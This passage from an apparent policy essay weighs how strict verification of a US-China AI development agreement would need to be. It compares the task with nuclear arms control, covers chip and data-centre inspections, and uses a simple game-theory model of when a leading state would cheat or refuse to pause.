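The argument for a stricter standard than in nuclear arms control is that a single undetected violation could do more damage. A violator who hid 50 extra missiles would still have faced thousands of American warheads. If a hidden AI programme could give its owner a decisive edge, its rival might be unable to recover. A 68 per cent chance of successful cheating would then be intolerable, even if cheating was unlikely. A government that believed this would want a figure closer to Gan's 5 per cent.

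Demanding more certainty can also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other state use that doubt to demand more assurance. This requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the first state's fear of spying. Better tools for analysing the data could make the cycle worse. For example, a record of when chips are out of service might help to verify an agreement, but a rival might also use it to learn how reliable a country's computing network is. SIPRI's book warns that a system designed to guarantee detection will produce so many ambiguous reports that the parties lose confidence in the treaty.

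Others would keep roughly the nuclear standard and speed up detection and response. Baker thinks this could work if states prepare. Engineers would need secure ways to check how chips are being used without exposing private data, at an acceptable price. States would also need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union also expanded inspections gradually, starting with each other's intermediate-range missiles and later adding long-range ones. Baker estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. But the analysis deals with training on thousands of specialised chips, and much less with small hidden clusters. Baker also notes that thresholds would ideally change as methods become more efficient.

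States could also respond faster by keeping researchers, data and chips ready for a restart. This would help even if monitoring did not improve, but a rival might see it as preparation to break the agreement.

For the United States and China, the nuclear standard with a faster response seems the most reasonable choice at present, because neither could be confident that a few months' lead in AI would let it disable the other's nuclear forces. This would change if automated research made such a lead much more valuable. The parties would then need either much cheaper monitoring or limits that took effect well before AI could automate research to that extent.

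There may also be no agreement to verify. Daley expects states to accept monitoring if neither thinks a small lead will become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected a monopoly would refuse, because monitoring would warn its rival and weaken its advantage. The follower might welcome the warning, but it can't create an agreement alone.

Changing one of Gan's assumptions shows how strong this objection is. Suppose the leader expects to win full control in a race instead of half, while a joint pause would still leave it with half. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2 to the leader, and a pause is worth 2.5, only 0.3 more. The chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from 32 to 70 per cent, because even if its rival catches it, it expects to win the race that follows. Reaching 70 per cent over a 12-month window would take about nine times as much monitoring as the leader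 would pay for. If the leader thought a race had less than a 34 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, it would refuse to pause even if monitoring were free.
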